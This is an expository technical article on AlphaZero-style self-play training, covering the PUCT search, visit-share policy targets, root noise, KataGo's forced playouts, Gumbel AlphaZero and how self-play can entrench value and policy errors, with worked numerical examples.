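# Self-play training in AlphaZero-style systems, and how search and training can reinforce each other's errors

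## The training loop and why it can improve without a teacher

AlphaZero is a computer program that learns board games by playing against itself. DeepMind presented it in 2017, and many later programs copy its design, in which a neural network guides a search through possible future moves. An AlphaZero-style system starts with only the rules of a game, without records of human games or a list of what makes a position good. It plays itself, trains its network on those games, and plays itself again with the improved network. This loop has produced programs stronger than any human at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Because the system generates every example its network learns from, those examples reflect whatever mistakes it makes at the time.

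The method suits two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and both players see the whole position, as they do in chess but not in poker. If such a game has to end, every position in it has a correct value: +1 if the player to move can force a win, -1 if the opponent can, and 0 if best play by both sides leads to a draw. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani et al., 2020) describes the goal of training as an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each the best possible answer to the other. Nobody gives the system the correct values, which are unknown for most positions in chess and Go.

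### The network and the search

The network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. The policy p gives each legal move a probability. The value v is a number from -1 to +1 that predicts the game's outcome for the player to move. In AlphaZero, both outputs come from one network with shared inner layers, but it is convenient to call the part that produces p the policy network and the part that produces v the value network.

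Before each move, the system runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) made up of many passes called simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through positions already examined until it reaches a new one. It picks each move by a rule called PUCT, which favours moves with a high average value so far, a high prior (the probability from the policy network) and few earlier visits. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search includes that value in the running average of every move on the path, flipping the sign at each step because what helps one player hurts the other. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, it uses the result given by the rules instead of a network evaluation. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning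 Algorithm*). The search outputs the share of visits that each move received.

That paper also gives a reason for averaging. Neural networks make scattered errors, which tend to cancel when averaged over a large set of positions. The alpha-beta search of older chess programs assumes the best line for each side, so it carries the largest single error up to the current position. The argument works for errors that differ from one position to the next. If the network overrates every position that follows a certain move by the same amount, the average is too high by that amount.

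### Once through the loop

The system searches the current position and obtains the visit shares, π. It picks a move according to those shares, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends. It then scores the final position by the rules of the game, giving an outcome z of +1, 0 or -1. For every position, the system stores the position s, the visit shares π, and z from the point of view of the player to move. These triples go into a replay buffer, a store of recent games.

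Training draws random positions from the buffer and adjusts θ, a little at a time, to lower the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The term −πᵀ log p, a cross-entropy, is small when the policy network gives high probability to the moves the search visited most. The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

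Suppose a position has three legal moves with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gives them 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 visits. The policy target is then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is about 1.09. It would fall to about 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly, so training shifts probability from the first move to the second. If the network had predicted v = 0.2 and the game ended in a loss, the value term adds 1.44 and training pulls v down.

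The updated network then guides the next games. AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor, required a new network to beat the old one first, but AlphaZero dropped that test. Both training targets come from the system's own play. The only outside information the network can learn from is the rules, which fix the legal moves and the score of a finished game.

### Where the method came from

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presents the idea as Expert Iteration. A fast network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a slow tree search (the expert), then guides the expert's next searches. The paper applies the method to Hex on a 9 by 9 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges.

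One of their experiments shows why the policy target consists of visit shares. They trained one network to predict only the move the search chose and another to predict the shares. The two were about equally bad at guessing the chosen move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, yet the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. The difference between two players' Elo ratings, which are computed from game results, predicts the score between them: a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of the time, and a 50-point lead to about 57%. Visit shares carry more information because they show when two moves are nearly equally good, so that confusing them does little harm.

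Training also improved the search. A search guided by the trained policy network won 97% of its games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The finished program defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

AlphaGo Zero followed later in 2017. An earlier AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning first from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games and started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but began from human data, by 89 to 11. The larger system rated 5,185 Elo with search, while its network alone, playing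 its most probable move, rated 3,055. Even at the end of training, the search played far better than the network it used, so the network could still learn from the policy target.

AlphaZero applied the training loop to chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same settings for each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports the final results. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. Independent training runs reached similar strength, so luck probably doesn't explain the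 results. However, these figures measure strength against particular opponents, and a program can win nearly every game while misjudging positions that never arise against those opponents.

### Improvement as policy iteration

The standard explanation of why the loop improves is policy iteration, a method from around 1960. A policy is a rule for choosing a move in every position. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy, by working out how well it does from each position, and improving it, by switching moves wherever the evaluation rates another move higher. For a single decision-maker with exact evaluations, a theorem guarantees that if each new move is at least as good as the old one when the old policy is followed afterwards, then the new policy as a whole is at least as good as the old policy. A finite problem has finitely many policies, so the process ends at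 an optimal one.

Silver and colleagues map AlphaGo Zero onto this scheme. The search is the improvement step, because its visit shares usually favour much stronger moves than the raw network does. The evaluation step is playing whole games with the search and recording the winner. Training then fits the network approximately to both results. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the improvement step more precisely. It shows that AlphaZero's visit shares closely track the solution of an optimisation problem that trades a higher expected value against staying close to the prior. The values in that problem are the search's own estimates, so where they are wrong, the search can push the policy strongly towards worse moves.

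The single-player guarantees may not carry over to two players. Silver and colleagues wrote that policy iteration extends naturally to games with alternating moves, but *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) calls the convergence of a computationally efficient two-player version an open problem. The theorem compares a new policy with an old one in a fixed environment. In self-play, the opponent is part of the environment and changes in the same update, so a move that was an improvement against the old opponent may be a poor one against the new one.

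The theory requires strong assumptions even with one player. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) treats AlphaZero in outline as policy iteration with sampled games and lookahead. It proves that such a scheme converges if every position keeps some chance of being a starting point, the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and the lookahead is deep enough. If rewards lose 10% of their weight with each step into the future, the condition requires an exhaustive lookahead of at least 30 steps, and the required depth grows without limit as the amount of discounting approaches zero. AlphaZero does not discount the final result at all, so the proof does not cover it. The condition is only sufficient, so training may still succeed without meeting it.

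Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) show that the worry is real with a counterexample in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*. In each of three states, the learner can "move" for a reward of one or "stay" for nothing, so always moving is best. The learner kept trying both choices in every state, yet under a sampling schedule designed to cause trouble, and from one particular set of initial estimates, 99.6% of runs settled where moving and staying looked equally good. The step sizes caused this. The learner had sampled the better choice more often, so each new result changed that estimate less, and updates to the worse choice kept pulling the policy away from the optimum. They also note that convergence does hold in problems where no state can recur before the end. Many board games have this property, including Hex and Connect Four, where the board fills up. A limit on game length has much the same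 effect if the move number counts as part of the position, and AlphaGo Zero stopped its games after 722 moves.

### From the last move back to the first

Correct play could spread without a teacher in games where positions cannot repeat. In one such game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

With one or two stones left, the player to move can win at once. The search tries that move, the rules score it as a win, and the search concentrates its visits on it. Training then teaches the network that piles of one and two are worth +1 to the player to move. With three stones, taking one or two leaves the opponent with a pile the network already scores correctly, so the search rates both moves as losing. The game results match, because the opponent now takes the win, and the network learns -1 for a pile of three. With four stones,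 removing one leaves the opponent in that lost position. A search that looks one move ahead finds this, although the last stone is still three moves away. Five stones work the same way, six turn out to be lost, and the correct values spread step by step to larger piles. The search only has to look as far as the nearest positions the network already scores correctly, even when the end of the game is much further away.

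In *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, Wang and Ross (2020) turned this kind of reasoning into a proof for single-player problems in which the same choice always has the same result. They number the states so that best play always moves to a later one. Once all the later states have the right choices, the best choice in the current state yields its true value the next time the learner tries it, and every worse choice yields less. The ranking is then correct and stays correct. The proof assumes that the learner starts repeatedly from every combination of state and choice, and that it stores each combination's value in a separate table entry instead of using a network.

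In a two-player game, an opponent's blunder can turn a lost position into a recorded win. With a single player, no run can make a state look better than it is, because the player can never score more than the best possible result. Two-player training avoids this error only if it learns the layers in order, so that the opponent already plays piles of one and two correctly by the time a pile of three supplies training data. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) uses the same backward induction on a two-player game tree, showing that a position gets the correct result once the search has resolved the positions below it.

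Real training is less orderly because a network generalises, so a lesson from one endgame changes its output in thousands of positions, some of them near the start of the game. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, attributes the speed of self-play to a natural curriculum, in which the opponent is always about as strong as the learner and the examples get harder as both improve. AlphaGo Zero's games fit that description fairly well. After 3 hours it captured stones greedily like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. A curriculum explains the speed of learning but not its correctness, since two players can improve together while sharing a mistake.

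There is direct evidence that correct play can fail to spread from the end of a game back to the beginning. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained a standard AlphaZero system on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. They compared its moves with those of an exact solver. On 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 boards, the system was right only some of the time in the early game and became consistently correct only when few squares remained, as we would expect if the spread had stalled before reaching the opening.

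### What the argument needs

Self-play has to visit every relevant position, meaning every position that a winning strategy can lead to, whatever the opponent replies. A player with such a strategy needs the right move in each of these positions and can ignore all other legal ones. But a system that plays only itself may never produce some of the stranger replies an opponent could make. Random noise in the search and varied starting positions widen the range of positions it visits.

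The search has to examine the decisive replies. In the stone game, there are at most two moves to check. A chess position often has 30 or more, which makes at least 900 combinations of a move and a reply, so a search of 800 simulations cannot examine them all. It uses the policy network's priors to choose which ones to examine. If the prior for the only reply that refutes a move is tiny, the search can miss that reply even though it comes immediately after the move.

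Training on recorded outcomes improves the value estimates only if those outcomes reflect good play from each position onward. The value target z is the result of one game between imperfect players, some of whose moves the system chose partly at random for variety. Averaging over many games removes the effect of this randomness, but it doesn't correct a mistake that both sides make every time, because all of those games end with the same wrong result.

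Finally, the network must be able to represent the answers and retain them. A table can change its entry for a pile of ten without changing its entry for a pile of two, but a network computes both from the same parameters, so new learning can damage what it learned earlier. Because everything learned later depends on those early lessons, the system must keep seeing endgames long after it has mastered them.

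Shah and colleagues proved a result for two-player games under three conditions much like these: exploring enough of the game, improving the estimates in the positions explored, and learning to generalise from them. Their concrete version uses random exploration, MCTS for improvement, and a learner that copies its answer from the most similar positions it has seen. It finds the equilibrium values to within an error of ε in on the order of ε^−(d+4) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position. No method can do better than about ε^−(d+2) in the worst case. With ten coordinates, halving the error multiplies the first figure by 2^14, or 16,384. AlphaZero can handle boards of hundreds of squares because real games have regularities that a neural network can learn, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the network learns the right ones.

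### Errors that correct themselves and errors that do not

When one of the conditions fails, the network develops an error. Kong and colleagues observe that errors in policy and value "do not remain isolated", because they shape the search targets in later self-play games. Sometimes those targets expose the error. A self-reinforcing error, however, shapes the system's own training data so that later training preserves or enlarges it.

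Suppose a chess network overrates capturing a distant pawn with the queen. The search favors the capture, so the system plays it game after game. In many of those games the opponent traps the queen and wins. Playing the mistaken move therefore fills the buffer with positions labeled -1. Training on them lowers the value network's estimate, and later searches avoid the capture.

Suppose that in another position a queen sacrifice wins by force in nine moves. The policy network gives it a prior of one in a thousand, and the value network scores the position after it at -0.9, because a side without a queen nearly always loses. Out of 800 simulations, the sacrifice gets one visit or none. The policy target for the sacrifice is therefore close to its prior, so training keeps the prior low. The system plays something else, no game in the buffer contains the sacrifice, and the value network is never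 trained on how such a game ends. The next round begins with the same two errors, slightly reinforced by training.

The difference arises partly because self-play tests moves the network overrates but not those it underrates. But the pawn capture was exposed as a mistake only because the opponent found the trap, and in self-play the opponent uses the same network. If the network had rated trapping the queen as low as it rated the sacrifice, the capture would have kept winning, and each win would have added another +1 to the buffer.

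## How search sets the policy target, and when it repeats the network's mistakes

The queen sacrifice never reached the training data because the search visited it at most once. A short formula determines how many visits a move gets, so we can calculate how small a move's prior must be for the search never to visit it, and how training then changes that prior.

### One simulation

For each move a in each position s of its tree, the search stores three numbers: the prior P(s,a), the visit count N(s,a), and Q(s,a), the average value of the simulations that went through the move, from the perspective of the player choosing it. Each simulation uses and updates these numbers in four steps.

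The first step is to select. Starting from the current position (the root of the tree), the search takes the move with the highest PUCT score,

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

and repeats this in each position it reaches until it leaves the tree. The sum counts the visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term grows slowly while the search is busy with other moves and drops when the search visits the move itself.

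Next, the search expands the tree by adding the new position, with an entry for each legal move and no visits yet. It runs the network once on the position to get the priors and a value v. Finally, it backs up v along the path. Each move on the path gains a visit, and its average then changes by (v − Q)/N, with the sign of v flipped for the opponent's moves. If a move has three visits averaging 0.2 and the fourth returns −0.6, its average falls to 0.

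*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates the selection rule with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, and both start with the same prior. The rule soon selects the better machine more often but never stops selecting the worse one, whose share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of plays. So with a fair prior, the search sorts good moves from bad ones.

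The policy target is each root move's share of the visits, so the average values Q affect it only by influencing which moves the search visits. A root move with no visits gets a target of zero, however good it is. Searching again does not help, because the same network builds the same tree from the same position. As Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the procedure contains no randomness unless the programmer adds some, despite the name "Monte Carlo".

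### A move that waits for 6,300 simulations

Suppose a position has two legal moves with priors of 0.999 and 0.001. Simulations through the first move average +0.1, an unvisited move counts as 0, and c is 1.5. After N simulations, all through the first move, the scores are:

- first move: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.999 × √N / (1 + N)
- second move: 0 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √N

At N = 800 they are 0.153 and 0.042. The second move overtakes the first only after about 6,300 simulations. Its real strength doesn't affect how long this takes, because the search has not evaluated it yet.

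A search of 800 simulations therefore produces a target of 1 for the first move and 0 for the second, and training pushes the second move's prior towards zero. If that prior falls to 0.0005, the search first visits the move after about 21,600 simulations. Each round of training makes the move harder for the next search to find, so if it is the better move, the error reinforces itself.

The wait also depends on the value that the search assumes for an unvisited move, and programs differ on this. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, describe AlphaZero with a starting value of 0. But according to Wu, AlphaZero counted an unvisited move as a complete loss, a detail that DeepMind's papers left ambiguous and a researcher later cleared up in a forum post. KataGo, the open-source Go program that Wu's paper introduces, starts from the value of the parent position and subtracts a penalty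 everywhere except at the root. MiniZero, a framework for comparing such algorithms, averages the visited moves together with one imaginary result of 0 in board games. Here is the wait in the two-move example under each rule, with c kept at 1.5:

| Rule for an unvisited move | Assumed value | Simulations before the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, at the root | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| MiniZero, board games | 0.05 | 2,750 |
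| Fixed at zero | 0 | 6,300 |
| KataGo, below the root | −0.1 | 19,700 |
| Complete loss | −1 | 540,000 |

An 800-simulation search misses the move under every rule. The harsh rules do have a benefit, because a search that tries fewer moves can look further ahead along each one. Wu cites experiments by the MiniGo project in which counting unvisited moves as losses made searches deeper and seemed to help learning.

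### Noise at the root

As a remedy, AlphaZero replaces each prior at the root with 0.75 × P + 0.25 × η before the search begins. The η values are random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so they add up to 1. With the setting used for Go, a few moves get most of the total.

If the second move in the example draws a share of 0.05, its prior rises from 0.001 to 0.01325 and its first visit comes after about 130 simulations. If the move keeps returning +0.5, it receives nearly all the remaining simulations and ends with about 83% of the visits. If the network scores the new position at −0.9, the search doesn't visit the move again, and its target is 1/800, or 0.00125, which is close to its original prior.

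The noise doesn't shrink with the prior, so even a move with a prior of zero would get its first visit after about 140 simulations if its share of the noise were 0.05. This limits how completely training can suppress a move at the root. The limit is weaker if unvisited moves count as losses. A move with the noised prior of 0.01325 would then need about 3,200 simulations to get its first visit, and its share of the noise would have to be about 0.11 for it to get one within 800.

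AlphaZero adds this noise only at the root. Suppose a tempting move loses to exactly one reply, and the network gives that reply a prior of 0.001. With the numbers above, the position after the tempting move would need thousands of visits before the search tried the reply, but the whole search has only 800. The search therefore overrates the move, and training on the resulting target makes the policy network play it more often. Noise can raise the reply's prior only if the system plays the tempting move in a game, because the position then becomes the root of the opponent's search.

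Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) note in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that adding noise to an already optimal policy can make the result worse.

### Forced playouts and target pruning

KataGo keeps the noise but changes what happens to the moves it brings in. In informal tests, Wu observed that the network may at first score a good move badly, and that the search may have to look several moves further to see its merit. One visit is too few for that. KataGo therefore requires every root move that has received any visit to receive at least

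n_forced = √(2 · P · Σ_b N)

visits, where P is the prior after noise. (Wu calls simulations "playouts".) In the two-move example, with a noised prior of 0.01325 and 800 simulations, this comes to 4.6, so the second move gets five visits where it might have had one. Wu reports that forcing costs no more than a few percent of additional playouts on average.

Most of the moves that noise promotes are bad, and the policy network shouldn't learn to play them just because the search was forced to visit them. So KataGo prunes the target before storing it. For every move except the most-visited one, it subtracts up to n_forced visits, as long as the move's PUCT score stays below that of the most-visited move, with both scores computed from the final averages. It then deletes any move left with a single visit. Pruning can also remove visits that weren't forced, if the search made them before another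 move turned out to be much better.

Forced playouts and pruning let KataGo explore without training the network to explore. But pruning also makes the target depend more heavily on each move's average value. If all five visits to the second move return −0.9, pruning removes them and the move's target becomes exactly zero. Zero is the right target if the move is bad, but if the move is good and five visits were too few to show it, zero is worse than the 0.00125 that AlphaZero would have stored.

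KataGo partly offsets this by slightly flattening the priors at the root before adding noise, which raises a prior of 0.001 to about 0.0012. In one example position, Wu found that the trained network ranked even very unlikely moves sensibly, with probabilities from 0.0002 down to 0.00001. He suggests that pruning may be the reason, but he did not train a network without it for comparison. Like AlphaZero's noise, forced playouts apply only at the root, so they don't direct the search to a neglected reply deeper in the tree.

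### The optimisation behind the visit shares

The trade-off between expected value and closeness to the prior has an exact form in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. Among all ways y of dividing probability between the moves, the search approximates the one that maximises

Σ_a q_a y_a − λ_N · KL(P, y)

Here q_a is the search's average value for move a. The penalty KL(P, y) = Σ_a P_a log(P_a / y_a) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when y equals the prior P and grows as y moves away from it. Its weight is λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N), where |A| is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. Because λ_N falls roughly as 1/√N, a longer search relies more on its values and less on the prior.

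The solution is

y_a = λ_N · P_a / (α − q_a)

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard give a helpful interpretation: apart from a small correction, this is the division of visits that makes every move's PUCT score equal, and α is the common score. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that move's exploration term. Over many simulations the scores draw together, so the visit shares approach the solution.

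In the two-move example, λ_N is 0.053 after 800 simulations. With values of 0.1 and 0, the exact solution gives the low-prior second move a probability of about 0.00035, roughly a third of its prior, whereas its visit share is zero. If the search's value estimate for the second move were +0.5, the solution would give it a probability of 0.87.

So a tiny prior hardly holds a move back once its value is known. The penalty weights each move by its prior, so it offers little resistance to changing the probability of a move with a prior of 0.001 in either direction. An unvisited move is held back because its q is a placeholder rather than a measurement, and the search solves the optimisation using that placeholder.

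The visit shares can also differ noticeably from the solution. If the solution stays fixed during the search, and each move counts as having one extra visit, the two differ by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) on any move. With 800 simulations, this bound is 0.00125 for two moves and 0.31 for the 362 moves available on an empty 19×19 Go board.

The paper proposes replacing visit shares with the exact solution, calculated from the search values. It tests this on MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that plans with learned rules, in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per step, MuZero learned faster and reached a higher score using the exact solution, mainly because it was a better training target. From about 24 simulations upwards, the two versions performed similarly. At 50, most of the remaining gain came from using the solution to choose moves inside the tree.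 Even when the root gets many visits, positions several moves down get only a few, so the problems of short searches persist there.

Frankston and Howard rebuild the whole search around this solution. Their version, RMCTS, distributes simulations in proportion to the priors, then works backwards from the end of each line, solving the optimisation at every position. In their one-player toy example, going left earns a reward of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between rewards of −3 and 2. The priors are equal throughout. Averaging by the priors would value the right turn at −0.5, so the player would go left. With 1,003 simulations, RMCTS solves the second choice first, values the right turn at 1.98 and gives it a probability of 98.4%.

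In the two-move example, RMCTS would give the 0.001 move a simulation in about four searches out of five, while PUCT gives it none. The solution would then use that single network evaluation. If the evaluation were +0.5, the target would jump to about 0.87, whether or not the evaluation was right. RMCTS also can't send more simulations to a move that looks promising, which Frankston and Howard acknowledge as a disadvantage. It is fast, though, because the network can evaluate many positions at once. In Connect Four, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, its networks matched those trained with the standard search in roughly a third of the training time.

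### When a short search makes the policy worse

Search can make a policy worse even when its evaluations are perfect. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so picking a move at random from the policy scores 0.2 on average. A program that spends two simulations on the two most probable moves and plays the better of them scores 0, because it never considers the winning move.

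Their alternative, Gumbel AlphaZero, begins by sampling the moves to examine. It draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The move with the highest total is then an exact random draw from the policy, and the top n moves are n draws without repetition. The search evaluates these n moves and plays the one with the highest

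g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is an increasing function, so a better value always adds more.

On average, a program that chooses moves this way does at least as well as the policy alone. Let A be the move with the highest g + log P, which is the move the policy alone would have played for these random numbers. If the program plays another move B, then B started with a lower total, so σ(q(B)) must be larger than σ(q(A)), which means B has a higher value than A. The same argument applies to every draw of the random numbers. In the three-move example, two samples include the winning move about 49% of the time, and with enough weight on the values the average result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

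When there are more simulations than sampled moves, Gumbel AlphaZero uses Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, it divides the budget into four equal phases. It spreads the first phase evenly over all 16 moves, drops the worse half, and continues with 8, 4 and then 2. In the two-move example, both moves enter the sample, so the move with a prior of 0.001 gets 400 of the 800 simulations. On a large Go board, only 16 of several hundred moves are sampled, so such a move can still be left out.

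The policy target also changes. It starts from the priors and adjusts each one according to the move's value. Unvisited moves get an estimate of the average value under the policy, so training no longer pushes their probabilities towards zero merely because the search didn't visit them.

The difference in training was large at small simulation budgets. On 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions only matched or slightly exceeded the originals on 19×19 Go and chess. The authors say that AlphaZero works well with many simulations, but this refers to overall strength, which a rare neglected move barely affects.

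Gumbel AlphaZero can also vary the amount of search during training. Wu and colleagues started with 2 simulations per move and raised the number to as many as 200 by the end. Their programs were stronger at 9×9 Go and Othello than programs trained with the same total simulation budget spread evenly.

However, the guarantee requires correct action values. Suppose the network in the three-move example scores the winning move at −1. Two samples always include at least one other move, which the network scores higher, so with enough weight on the values the program never plays the winning move. Its average result falls to 0, below the original policy's 0.2. Sampling makes the search look at more moves, but a consistent error in the values can still cause the update to make the policy worse.

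### Comparing improvement rules in 2026

If the values are unreliable, it makes sense to trust some of them less than others. This is the idea of Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. Their rule multiplies each move's prior by

exp(A(a) / η(a)), with η(a) = β(τ² + σ²(a)) / τ²

and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here A(a), the advantage, is the move's estimated value minus the average under the policy, σ²(a) is the uncertainty of that advantage, and τ² and β are constants. A large uncertainty gives a small change. In a tree search, they treat the uncertainty of a move's value as proportional to 1/N(a), so a move with few visits stays closer to its prior. Gumbel AlphaZero applies one scale to all moves, set by the visit count of the most-visited move.

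They trained programs on 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move and five independent runs per version. After 34 million training positions, the new rule was 107.8 Elo points stronger than standard Gumbel AlphaZero, an expected score of about 65%. They then added a Q critic, an extra network output that predicts a separate value for every move, including unvisited ones. The lead grew to 277 points, or a score of about 83%. The standard version became weaker with the critic, which fits the idea behind the rule, because the critic's predictions vary more in quality and the standard version cannot discount the poor ones.

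In a second experiment, every search method used the same trained network, so only the search differed. The tests covered chess and 9×9 Go with 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations. The new rule with the critic was strongest at every budget in both games. Without the critic, it equalled or beat the standard Gumbel rule at most budgets, but not at 8 and 24. PUCT came last in almost every setting, though it gained much more from the critic than the standard Gumbel rule did.

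The two-move example helps explain why the critic matters to PUCT. A critic replaces the placeholder with a prediction. If it predicts +0.5 for the second move, the search tries the move after 12 simulations instead of 6,300. If it wrongly predicts −0.9, the search tries the move only after about 446,000 simulations.

These results are good evidence that PUCT wastes information at budgets up to 256 simulations. They are weaker evidence about AlphaZero at 800. The shared network came from Gumbel training, which may have favored the Gumbel searches. Oren and colleagues also tuned the new rule's two constants on 9×9 Go at 64 simulations but left the other methods at their published settings. That could account for part of the new rule's lead in Go, though the same constants also worked in chess.

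The rule's mathematics assumes that errors are random and average zero. Oren and colleagues also tested it with systematic errors, which they introduced in small mazes by replacing exact evaluation with a single update step. Their rule still performed best of those tested, but by a smaller margin, and that margin no longer grew as they added noise.

They also identify a source of bias in the search itself. A move can become the most visited partly because its first few evaluations happened to be too high. Unlike random error, this excess does not shrink as visits increase. They had no correct values for checking their Go network's errors, so they compared its predictions on 8,192 positions with its own evaluations one move later. This check can't detect a mistake that the network makes both before and after the move.

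### How much lookahead reduces value errors

How much damage can a wrong value do if the search looks several moves past it? For a single decision-maker there is a standard bound. It assumes that rewards lose value by a factor γ with each step into the future, that the value estimates are within δ of the current policy's true values in every state, and that the lookahead examines every sequence of H choices exactly. After many rounds of policy iteration, the policy then falls short of the optimum by at most

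2γ^H δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^H))

The search applies the estimates H steps ahead, so an error of δ counts for only γ^H δ. That error can make one option look too good and another too bad, which gives the factor of 2. The policy can repeat the resulting mistake at every later step, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). Part of each round's shortfall also carries over to the next, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ^H).

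With γ = 0.9, the bound is 180δ for one step of lookahead, 10.7δ for ten and 0.89δ for thirty. Much of the 180δ comes from training repeatedly on imperfect estimates. For a single one-step lookahead from a fixed estimate, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves a limit of ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), or 11ε at the same γ. Its assumptions differ somewhat, because the estimate must be an upper or lower bound on the optimal value, and ε is the largest gap between the two bounds.

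AlphaZero meets these assumptions only in part. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses lookahead with errors in the model of the environment, in the values at the end of the lookahead, and in the planning itself, when the search fails to find the best sequence of actions. A board-game program knows the rules, so it has no model error, but it still has planning error because PUCT skips moves with low priors. One skipped reply can make a losing line look winning, however deep the search goes elsewhere. AlphaZero also doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1), and the standard bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

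For two players, *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* proves a similar result for a method that looks H steps ahead, follows the chosen strategies for m more steps and fits a value function to the results. The paper's bound is small when the function can represent the true values well, but it also depends on which states the method uses for fitting. In the standard bound, δ is the largest error in any state, not the average. A value network could be accurate to within 0.05 on nearly every position in its own games, but δ would still be close to 2 if the network scored one kind of lost position as a win.

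## How game results train the value network, and how wrong values persist

A value network that scores a lost position as a win usually learned that score from its own games. Training on the value target z, the game's final outcome, teaches the network who tends to win from a position when the program plays itself, and that may differ from who would win with perfect play. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous choices such as how hard to push, calls the final outcome an unbiased but high-variance target. The outcome is unbiased as a measure of how the players who produced the game perform from that position, but it can be a badly biased measure of the position's correct value.

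### One result for a whole game

A self-play game supplies many policy targets but, as Wu puts it, "only one noisy binary result". KataGo's main run stored 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, so on average about 57 positions share each result. If a blunder on move 180 changes who wins, it also changes the value label of the positions stored from that game's opening.

Each game from an even position returns +1 or −1, although the position's true value is 0. It takes about 100 games to bring the average within roughly 0.1 of that value, and 10,000 to bring it within 0.01. Beyond the first few moves, hardly any position recurs that often, so the network has to pool results from positions it represents similarly. It could learn very little without pooling, but pooling also gives an exceptional position, such as the one after a sound queen sacrifice, the same value as the positions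 it resembles.

KataGo learns more from each game by also predicting the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If Black loses because a group in one corner dies, z is −1 for the whole position, while the ownership target locates the error in that corner. When Wu removed these extra targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest effect among the six components he tested.

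### A refutation found one time in ten

Suppose White is to move in a lost position, but it is lost only because Black has a single winning reply to White's best try. Every other reply loses for Black. If Black finds the winning reply with probability p, White's average result is

(1 − p) · (+1) + p · (−1) = 1 − 2p

With p = 0.1, the average result is +0.8, although the correct value is −1. Predicting the average minimizes the expected squared error, which is 0.36 at +0.8. Predicting −1 would give an expected squared error of 3.6, ten times as much, so training would move a network that started with the correct value away from it.

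Now suppose White can force this position from an earlier one, where a quieter move leads to a draw. The search values the forcing move at +0.8 and the quieter move at 0. With equal priors, 800 simulations and c = 1.5, the formula for visit shares gives the forcing move about 97% of the visits, so the policy network learns to prefer the move that leads to the lost position. Black's searches use the same values with the sign flipped, so when Black has a choice, it avoids this position even though it should win from there.

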